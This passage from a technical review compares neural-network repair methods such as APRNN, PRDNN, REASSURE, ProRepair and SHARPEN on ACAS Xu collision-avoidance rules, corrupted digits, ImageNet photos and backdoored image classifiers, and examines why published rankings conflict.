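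PRDNN cannot handle five-dimensional boxes, so they gave it 1,368 points spread evenly through the same boxes, an average of 57 per box. Its repaired network still violated the specification between those points. They then tested both repairs on unseen violations outside the boxes and on a very large set of points where the original network was safe. The counts below marked "about" are calculated from the published percentages.

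| | APRNN | PRDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Repair set | 24 whole boxes | 1,368 points in the boxes |
| Repair time | 56 s | 848 s |
| Violations fixed, of 169,625 | 169,625 (100%) | about 157,000 (92.58%) |
| Safe points made unsafe, of 283,772,487 | about 1.70 million (0.60%) | about 1.28 million (0.45%) |

A property drawdown of 0.60% can represent more points than a generalization of 100%, because the two percentages refer to sets of very different sizes. APRNN's repair made about ten times as many safe points unsafe as it made unsafe points safe. For PRDNN the ratio is about eight to one.

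Whether the repairs made the network less safe overall depends on how the researchers sampled the two sets. If they sampled both from the same space at the same density, the original network violated the rules at about 0.06% of the points outside the boxes. That rate would rise to 0.60% after APRNN's repair and to 0.45% after PRDNN's, including the violations PRDNN left unfixed. If they sampled violations more thinly than safe points, the ratio of the repaired rate to the original rate would be smaller.

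Tao and colleagues give the sizes of the two sets but not the sampling rule. The totals are irregular, as they would be if the points came from a fine grid over the input space, sorted by whether the original network was safe at each one. A direct comparison would then be fair, but the grid is only a guess. The counts also leave out the violations inside the 24 boxes, all of which APRNN fixed. Those boxes would have to contain more than 1.5 million grid points with violations to offset the damage.

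Repairing a network to satisfy one rule may also make it violate another. As Katz and colleagues worded them, Property 8 allows "clear of conflict", while Properties 3 and 4 forbid it when the other aircraft is directly ahead. A weight change that favors "clear of conflict" in the repaired boxes could therefore create violations of Properties 3 and 4 elsewhere. Counting the new violations separately for each rule would show whether this happened.

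### Every input a rule covers

In a further experiment, Tao and colleagues put the entire input space of the five rules into the repair set. They divided it into 230 larger boxes and each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles, for a total of 27,600 simplices. APRNN repaired all of them in 102 seconds, less than twice as long as it took for the earlier 24 boxes.

Simplices suit the method because each has only six corners. A linear function of five inputs has six adjustable numbers, five slopes and a constant, so it can match any values at the six corners of a simplex but rarely those at all 32 corners of a box. Dividing each box into simplices therefore lets the network have a different slope in each part of the box. Neighboring simplices share their faces, so the proof leaves no gaps like those between slices.

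Full coverage removes every violation of the five rules, including those nobody had found, and cannot make any point unsafe that was safe under those rules. The 24-box test left both questions open, but full coverage settles them without a test set. The full repair is also fast, so there is little reason to repair only some of the boxes in a network with so few inputs.

In 2025, Ma and colleagues extended the test to 36 ACAS Xu networks, using only Property 2, which applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks in an average of 4.4 seconds, while APRNN repaired eight, taking 20 to 26 seconds each. ProRepair ended with the space divided into 22 to 445 parts. Its usual verifier cannot decide some hard cases, so the researchers also ran a slower, complete verifier each time the number of parts doubled, starting at 100.

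### Conflicting results for N₂,₉

APRNN failed on 28 networks in this comparison. One of them is N₂,₉, which Tao and colleagues report repairing for all five rules, including Property 2. Ma and colleagues do not explain the individual failures, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

In the 2017 wording of Property 2, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which means it must not be the network's last choice. Ma and colleagues use a much stronger requirement, that it have the lowest score, which makes it the advisory the network gives. Tao and colleagues must also have used something stricter than the 2017 wording, because "not the highest" is satisfied if any of the other four advisories scores higher, and a linear program cannot choose among these alternatives.

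The stronger wording probably did not cause the failure. APRNN can change the final bias for "clear of conflict", and lowering that bias far enough makes that advisory's score the lowest at every input in a bounded region, whatever the network's other parameters are. The only obstacle would be the limit of 5 that Ma and colleagues placed on each parameter change.

The way each group divided the space is a more likely cause. APRNN has to keep every ReLU unit either on or off throughout each part, which is harder when the parts are large. Tao's group used 27,600 simplices for five rules, while Ma's group describes more than 500 manually chosen parts for one rule. APRNN also adjusts the layers in stages that the user selects, and a poor choice can leave the linear program without a solution. Running APRNN on N₂,₉ with the original division and stages, but with the newer wording of the rule,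 would show which difference matters. Until someone does so, the count of eight out of 36 does not establish that APRNN cannot repair the other 28 networks under settings other than the one group's.

### Damage to the other advisories

The same change to the final bias would also repair all 36 networks. It alters one number in each, requires no search, and satisfies Ma and colleagues' version of Property 2 at every input. But the repaired networks would output "no conflict" even when a collision is imminent. A success rate of 36 out of 36 is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also measure how the repair changed the rest of each network's behavior.

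The five rules that Tao and colleagues used exclude this network, because two of them forbid "clear of conflict" in some encounters. But a useless network can still satisfy all five. One example is a network that always gives "weak left" the lowest score and "clear of conflict" the second lowest, with both scores small. In the 2017 wording, Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant, Property 2 requires that this score not be the highest, Properties 3 and 4 require that it not be the lowest, and Property 8 allows "weak left" to have the lowest score. So when Tao and colleagues call their repaired network "provably safe", the phrase can mean only that it satisfies these rules.

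Neither tool is designed to make such a crude repair. APRNN minimizes the changes to the outputs and weights, and ProRepair stops once its proof succeeds. But APRNN's repaired network can bend only on the faces between simplices, which need not match where the original network bent, so its scores have probably shifted across much of the space. The proof doesn't limit how many advisories changed from one permitted choice to another, and outside the rules' input space it doesn't limit the changes at all.

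Ma and colleagues did not measure accuracy on these networks because the ACAS Xu training and test data are not public. Instead, they report the number of parts in the final division, which indicates how hard the proof was but not how much the network changed. They could have measured the change without data or labels by running the original and repaired networks on random encounters outside the scope of Property 2 and counting how often their advisories differ. Frequent disagreement would be a clear warning, since the repair did not need to change those advisories.

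HCAS, the simplified system with three inputs, does have usable data. Fu and Li's tests of PRDNN on it, described earlier, show how large the hidden damage can be. Repairing all 87 faulty regions broke none of the correct regions under the mirror-image rule, but it caused a net loss of about one advisory in eight. Repairing only 20 regions reduced accuracy even more.

The ACAS Xu repairs may have done much less harm, because APRNN and ProRepair use different methods from PRDNN, and the HCAS network's scores are unusually close together. But the published ACAS Xu results don't rule out a loss of this size, because a network can satisfy a rule everywhere and still have such a loss.

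Patches control this kind of damage much better. Fu and Li report that REASSURE repairs faulty areas with little or no change in accuracy, and its locality theorem gives a reason to expect the same on HCAS. A steep enough patch also protects the mirror-image regions, provided they do not border the repaired area.

This is hard to extend to ACAS Xu because REASSURE needs a list of every faulty linear region, and its definition of area repair assumes that the specified area consists of whole linear regions. Listing 87 regions is manageable for a small network with three inputs, but Tao and colleagues point out that the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth and that the tool cannot find the faulty ones itself. An engineer who wants full coverage of an ACAS Xu rule therefore has to use a method that changes shared weights, and then check the advisories that the rule doesn't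 mention.

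## Comparing the methods on corrupted and backdoored images

Such full coverage isn't feasible for image classifiers, so researchers compare repairs by drawdown and generalization gain on test images. Most of the figures come from two studies, one published in 2023 by Tao and colleagues, who built APRNN, and the other in 2025 by Ma and colleagues, who built ProRepair. Each group ran the competing tools itself and found its own tool best.

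### Foggy digits in 2023

Tao and colleagues repaired three MNIST networks on the first 100 foggy digits of MNIST-C. Before repair, the networks classified 5% to 15% of these correctly. The drawdown set was the 10,000 clean test digits, and the generalization set was 9,000 other foggy digits. Each entry gives drawdown, then generalization gain, in percentage points, with the repair time in brackets.

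| Network | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 1.28 / 31.53 (5 s) | 2.13 / 23.34 (187 s) | 0 / 0 (490 s) | 0 / 0 (under 1 s) |
| 9 × 100 | 2.72 / 19.13 (92 s) | 9.55 / 9.18 (11 s) | 0 / 0 (1,503 s) | 0 / 0 (under 1 s) |
| 9 × 200 | 1.38 / 24.69 (372 s) | 3.92 / 6.55 (15 s) | 0 / 0 (15,356 s) | 0 / 0 (under 1 s) |

APRNN had lower drawdown and higher gain than PRDNN on all three networks. On the 9 × 100 network, PRDNN lost slightly more accuracy on clean digits than it gained on foggy ones. On the largest network, REASSURE took more than four hours and only matched a table of stored answers, because its patches rarely affect other images.

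The choice of layer explains some of these differences, but not all. On the 9 × 200 network, APRNN edited the seventh layer and PRDNN edited the second, so the difference in their results could come from the method, the layer or both. On the 9 × 100 network, both tools started from the sixth layer, and APRNN still did much better. PRDNN is unlikely to have done worse because it was used poorly, since Aditya Thakur helped build both tools.

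### Fifteen corruptions in 2025

For each of the 15 kinds of corruption in MNIST-C, Ma and colleagues repaired a 6 × 100 network on 100 corrupted digits that it misclassified. They report accuracy after repair, so the drawdowns and gains below are calculated from their figures.

| Tool | Average drawdown | Average gain | Median gain | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 0.69 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 1.6 s |
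| APRNN | 2.9 | 5.0 | −0.2 | 100 s |
| PRDNN | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 | 5 s |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,921 s |

The medians are much lower than the averages because a few severe corruptions provide most of the gain. Fog and brightness alone account for nearly four fifths of APRNN's total. Before repair, the network classified 23.2% of the foggy digits correctly, compared with 94.2% of digits with a dotted line drawn across them. The results for these two corruptions, again as drawdown and gain, are very different:

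| Tool | Fog | Dotted line |
|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 1.8 / 58.7 | −0.3 / 0.5 |
| APRNN | 2.6 / 33.0 | 0.9 / −1.2 |
| PRDNN | 6.9 / 6.8 | 0.7 / −0.7 |
| REASSURE | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.3 |

When a network misreads few digits before repair, the repair can easily break more than it fixes. APRNN and PRDNN each had a negative gain on 8 of the 15 corruptions. For example, repairing the network on 100 digits with zigzag lines left it slightly worse at reading other digits with zigzag lines. ProRepair had a positive gain on all 15, but the gain was less than one point on six of them.

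ProRepair's average drawdown is slightly too low because one of the 15 "corruptions" leaves the digits unaltered, so the clean test set contains the images used for the repair. In that case, the drawdown is −0.98 points, which means the repaired network classifies 98 more digits correctly, close to the 100 that the repair was meant to fix. Leaving this case out raises the average from 0.69 to about 0.8 points.

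The layer-LP tools also have less drawdown on the 6 × 100 network than on the two deeper networks Ma and colleagues tested, a 9 × 100 and a 9 × 200. Across all three networks, the average drawdown was 1.76 points for ProRepair, 8.97 for APRNN and 10.39 for PRDNN. If the three networks count equally, the averages on the two deeper ones must have been about 2 points for ProRepair, 12 for APRNN and 14 for PRDNN. APRNN also found no repair in some cases, such as rescaled digits on the 9 × 200 network.

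Tao and colleagues measured drawdowns of only 2.72 and 1.38 points for APRNN on networks of these sizes from the same public collection. They tested only fog, but APRNN's drawdown for fog on the 6 × 100 network was 2.6 points, only slightly below its average of 2.9, so the gap probably comes from the choice of layer or other settings. Ma and colleagues write that they tried their best to find the best-performing layer for each rival tool, but do not list the layers.

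### Large photograph classifiers

APRNN was the only tool in the 2023 comparison to produce results for full-size ImageNet classifiers. Tao and colleagues repaired ResNet152 and VGG19 on 50 misclassified photographs at a time, editing a late convolutional layer of ResNet152 and a fully connected layer near the end of VGG19. They report top-1 accuracy, where the correct label must score highest, and top-5 accuracy, where it must be among the five highest.

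| Network | Repair set | Top-1 drawdown | Top-5 drawdown | Top-1 gain | Top-5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | natural adversarial examples | 1.33 | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| VGG19 | natural adversarial examples | 0.72 | 0.33 | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet152 | foggy photographs | 1.32 | 0.56 | 19.0 | 11.5 |
| VGG19 | foggy photographs | 0.02 | 0.00 | 23.0 | 20.0 |

After the fog repair, VGG19 correctly classified about ten fewer of the 50,000 validation images. In the other three repairs, the drop in top-5 accuracy was at most half the drop in top-1 accuracy, which suggests that the correct label often fell only a few places in the ranking.

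We can't rank APRNN against other methods from these results, because PRDNN ran out of memory and there was no fine-tuning baseline. The gains were measured on the same 50 photographs at other fog severities.

### Backdoored images

Ma and colleagues give each tool 50 images that carry a backdoor trigger and require the correct label for each. The triggers include a white square in the corner, a faint random pattern blended into the whole image, and a watermark. In most tests, every triggered image gets the same wrong label. In the "all-to-all" version, the wrong label is the class after the correct one in the list.

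The table shows results from five of their tests, converted to drawdown and gain. It includes SEAM and I-REPAIR, which also receive some clean images and give no guarantee. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Network, dataset, trigger | ProRepair | PRDNN | APRNN | SEAM | I-REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, white square | 3.1 / 77.7 | 1.2 / 24.5 | 0.7 / 18.1 | 49.6 / 29.2 | 8.8 / 44.9 |
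| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 1.5 / 83.8 | 0.1 / 22.2 | 0.1 / 12.6 | 42.1 / 42.2 | 1.8 / 74.7 |
| ResNet18, GTSRB, blended | 1.3 / 88.6 | 36.5 / 8.6 | 40.1 / 5.4 | 20.7 / 58.0 | 5.5 / 6.0 |
| VGG11, GTSRB, blended | 0.9 / 87.6 | 89.2 / 9.4 | 92.2 / 10.6 | 17.1 / 54.3 | 1.1 / 0.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100, watermark | 3.1 / 37.8 | 57.1 / 4.5 | 55.0 / 5.3 | 34.0 / 1.9 | 21.3 / 2.9 |

In the VGG11 test, the PRDNN and APRNN repairs both had 100% efficacy, since all 50 images in the specification got the correct label. But accuracy on clean traffic signs, which efficacy does not measure, fell from 97.6% to 8.4% after the PRDNN repair and to 5.4% after the APRNN repair.

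On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the same two tools did less damage than ProRepair with both the white square and the all-to-all trigger. But they generalized poorly, fixing fewer than 30% of the other triggered images.

I-REPAIR did nearly as well as ProRepair on the all-to-all trigger but achieved almost nothing on blended triggers. Giving it more faulty images or more clean data didn't help with the blended triggers. The measure is somewhat unfair to SEAM, because SEAM can make the network forget the attacker's label without restoring the correct one.

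The damage from layer-LP repair depended mostly on the type of network. Across the 24 tests with a single target label, APRNN completed 22 repairs and PRDNN 21. The network lost more than half of its original accuracy in eight of APRNN's repairs and ten of PRDNN's, and all 18 were on VGG networks. APRNN's average drawdown was about 12 points on ResNet18 and 63 on the VGG networks.

Yet VGG19 lost less than one point when APRNN's developers repaired it. They repaired a different kind of fault, and a backdoor may require changes to earlier layers. The settings may also matter. Editing a whole layer of a large network takes too much memory, so Ma and colleagues let the solver change only some rows of the weight matrix, using the range from APRNN's original setup. A range that suits a very large VGG network may leave too few useful weights in a small one, so that the solver has to change them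 more to fit the same 50 images. Repeating the VGG11 repairs with other rows would test this.

ProRepair took at most 2.3 seconds per repair in these 24 tests. APRNN took between two minutes and half an hour, and PRDNN took up to 6.4 hours.

### Larger repair sets and other activation functions

When Ma and colleagues increased the number of backdoored images from 10 to 100, PRDNN and APRNN generalized better but failed more often, because the linear program had no solution or ran out of memory, particularly on datasets with many classes. ProRepair kept its accuracy stable and generalized well even from small repair sets.

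The size of the repair set matters far more for APRNN when the network does not use ReLU. Tao and colleagues repaired 3 × 100 MNIST networks that use Hardswish or GELU, two smooth activation functions similar to ReLU. GELU is the usual choice in transformers. The entries again give drawdown and gain.

| Foggy digits repaired | Hardswish | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 / 5.54 | 0.05 / 1.38 |
| 10 | 9.15 / 13.08 | 13.24 / 6.49 |
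| 50 | 25.61 / 17.53 | 32.60 / 8.66 |
| 100 | 25.28 / 25.44 | 42.21 / 13.80 |

With 100 digits, the GELU repair lost about three times as much accuracy on clean digits as it gained on foggy ones. The ReLU network of the same size lost only 1.28 points and gained 31.53.

The shape of the functions probably explains the difference. Hardswish outputs zero when a unit's sum is −3 or less and the sum itself when it is 3 or more, but it is curved in between. APRNN requires each unit to be on a straight piece at every repaired input, so it must push many sums out of the curved range. GELU has a similar shape but only approaches the two straight lines. A ReLU unit is always on a straight piece, so APRNN only has to keep it there. Each additional image adds more of these conditions, which would explain why repairing one image is nearly harmless but repairing 100 is not.

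ProRepair doesn't need piecewise-linear activation functions, because its verifier can bound curved ones. On backdoored networks with GELU, its drawdown was 1.4 points for traffic signs and 1.9 for CIFAR-10, with gains of 84.5 and 60.8 points. With tanh, the drawdowns were 1.4 and 3.9 points. These results can't be compared directly with APRNN's, because the networks and the fault are different. APRNN's code supports only ReLU on networks of this size.

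Ma and colleagues also tested Leaky ReLU, which lets through a small fraction of each negative sum, but their traffic-sign results for it look unreliable. Their accuracy and generalization figures for SEAM and I-REPAIR are the same, to two decimal places, as the ones they report elsewhere for an ordinary ReLU network. One set may have been copied by mistake.

### The dispute over 16-pixel regions

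The two groups' conflicting drawdowns for APRNN on boxes in which 16 pixels vary, mentioned in the previous section, come from setups that were similar in many ways:

| | Tao and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | MNIST 3 × 100 | MNIST 3 × 100 |
| Images | 5 misclassified foggy digits | misclassified training digits, 20 repairs |
| Pixels that vary | first 16 nonzero pixels, or 16 random ones | first 16 nonzero pixels |
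| Largest change per pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer repaired | second, after making the first linear on the box | not stated |
| Computer memory | 384 GB | 256 GB |
| Largest drawdown | under 0.5 points | 20.13 points |

Ma and colleagues argue that the large number of corners caused the damage by forcing excessive changes to the weights. But the boxes have the same number of corners in both experiments, and the repairs took about the same time, so the number of corners cannot explain why the results differ. In their own tests with fewer than ten pixels, APRNN never lost more than 1.28 points. The figure of 20.13 also comes from the worst of their completed repairs, so a typical repair did less harm.

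The choice of images is a more plausible explanation. The training digits that a network still gets wrong after training are likely to be oddly written or mislabeled. Forcing the intended label on such a digit may change the network's answers for similar clean digits, and the drawdown set consists of clean digits. A foggy digit probably activates a rather different set of units than a clean one does, so correcting it should interfere less with the answers for clean digits.

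The varying pixels may also differ. A clean MNIST digit has a black, zero-valued background, so its first 16 nonzero pixels lie at the top of the pen stroke. Fog brightens the background, so the first 16 in a foggy digit are probably near the edge of the image, where clean digits are blank. Changes to the weights on those pixels would then not affect clean digits. However, Tao and colleagues also varied randomly chosen pixels and found little difference in drawdown, which counts against this explanation.

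The layer could also be responsible. Running APRNN on the training digits with its developers' settings would be the simplest way to separate these causes. One of the two APRNN failures that Ma and colleagues report was caused by a lack of memory and might not have happened on the other group's larger machine.

APRNN lost more accuracy than ProRepair on color images. On CIFAR-10 with 8 varying inputs, its accuracy fell by 7.99 points, compared with about 1 point for ProRepair. On traffic signs with 9 varying inputs, it fell by 8.70 points, compared with about 2 for ProRepair. Tao and colleagues ran no region repairs on color images, so there is no second result to check these against.

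### A search guided by Shapley values

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a heuristic method that works without gradients. SHARPEN estimates how much each unit contributes to the network's output using a fast approximation of Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's result among its members according to what each contributes.

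To repair a backdoor, the method runs a triggered image through the faulty network and a clean version of the same network. It selects the layers whose contributions differ most between the two, then the units that differ most within those layers. In a test on one network, selecting 20 units gave the best result. An evolutionary search then tries random changes to the selected weights, keeps the better ones and samples the next changes near them. The search's objective combines the attack's success rate, clean accuracy, the units' activations and the size of the change.

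How well the repair works depends heavily on which units it changes. On a VGG13 network with a white-square trigger, changing the top-ranked units cut the attack's success rate by 99.1%, while changing the same number of random units cut it by 0.5%. But the procedure needs a clean reference network. In the backdoor example, this is the network from before the attack, which an engineer could use instead of repairing the attacked one.

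Sun and colleagues also ran APRNN, which provides a second estimate of how much APRNN damages backdoored networks. They appear to report relative changes, which the table converts to points of drawdown.

| Tested by | Network and dataset | White square | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | ResNet18, GTSRB | 6.2 | 40.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | ResNet18, GTSRB | 4.5 | 27.2 |
| Ma and colleagues | VGG11, CIFAR-10 | repair failed | 48.9 |
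| Sun and colleagues | VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 8.9 | 1.4 |

The two groups' results roughly agree for ResNet18 but not for VGG. Sun and colleagues found that APRNN lost at most 2.6% of the original accuracy on a larger VGG16 network. So APRNN does not always ruin VGG networks, which makes it more likely that unsuitable settings caused much of the damage in the 2025 tests.

The two studies define success differently. Sun and colleagues count how often a triggered image still gets the attacker's label, so any other label, even a wrong one, counts as a success. By that measure, APRNN removed 93% to 99.9% of the attack on VGG13. The 2025 tests on CIFAR-10 counted only the correct label as a success, and there APRNN gained at most 18.1 points with a single target label. Both results can be true because a repaired network may stop calling a triggered ship an airplane and call it a truck instead.

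Sun and colleagues rank the methods by a score that adds the percentage reduction in attack success to the percentage change in accuracy. SHARPEN has the best average score on every network. On VGG16 with the white square, SHARPEN scored 88.5 and APRNN 88.1, but SHARPEN lost 11.3% of the network's accuracy and APRNN lost 0.1%. SHARPEN ranks higher there only because it reduced attack success more, and a user who cares mainly about clean accuracy would prefer APRNN's repair.

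Two of the ResNet18 results need caution. SHARPEN raised clean accuracy by an average of 4.7%, but the backdoored networks started at only about 87%, while the ResNet18 in the study's adversarial tests had 99.0%. Poisoning had probably harmed the backdoored networks, so the repair may have recovered lost accuracy. The other result, a 19.86% gain for the heuristic method INNER from a base of 86.89%, is impossible because it would put accuracy above 100%. The average behind SHARPEN's claimed lead of 10.56 points over INNER includes this figure.

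On adversarial images, SHARPEN reduced the attack's success rate by 95.0% on VGG13 and 99.8% on ResNet18, and lost less than 1% of accuracy on each. APRNN reduced it by 68.6% and 96.7% respectively, but lost 34% of ResNet18's accuracy.

### Why the rankings are unstable

A repair method can look good or useless depending on which layer the tester chooses. *DeepProv* (2025), a paper on another heuristic repair method, reports results for each layer of an MNIST network under a simple gradient attack. Before repair, the network classified 5.3% of the attacked images correctly.

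| Layers repaired | Accuracy under attack | Drawdown on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| First | 63.7% | 0.2 |
| Second | 10.8% | 2.5 |
| Third | 9.0% | 1.9 |
| All three | 73.1% | 0.6 |

Someone who tried only the second or third layer would conclude that the method barely works. Developers know from experience which layers suit their own tool, but they have to search for the right layer in a competing tool. The "best-performing" layer may mean the one with the least drawdown or the one with the most gain. APRNN, SEAM and SHARPEN have further settings that can matter as much as the choice of layer.

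Taking repair images from the test set can also favor a method. Ma and colleagues do this for both corrupted and backdoored images, and Sun and colleagues use 1,000 test images for backdoor repair. With 50 or 100 repair images, the overlap has little effect on accuracy, but a method that can learn from 1,000 test images may gain a real advantage.

The closest to a neutral comparison is *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, by You, Mo and colleagues (2025). They cite an interview study in which practitioners said they distrusted repair methods because each paper used different data and setups, and because some papers repaired networks with part of the test set. They collected 36 methods, excluded 19 that they could not reproduce or adapt, and ran 16 in a single setup. They tested ordinary misclassifications but not backdoors.

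Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network on selected or additional data corrected the most errors and raised accuracy the most. This fits the earlier MNIST comparison, where retraining on the full data matched REASSURE. Methods that edit a layer raised overall accuracy more than methods that edit individual units, but corrected fewer errors. All the methods worked less well on larger networks.

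No method combined the best repair with higher accuracy while preserving fairness, robustness and backward compatibility. You and colleagues measure backward compatibility by the break rate, which the developers' own comparisons of APRNN, ProRepair and SHARPEN omit.

Only two of the 16 methods, REASSURE and 3M-DNN, edit layers, and the researchers limited 3M-DNN to one part of each network because it requires a lot of computation. That removes its main feature, changing several layers together. The study does not include PRDNN, APRNN, ProRepair or SHARPEN, so its results cannot settle the disagreements about them.
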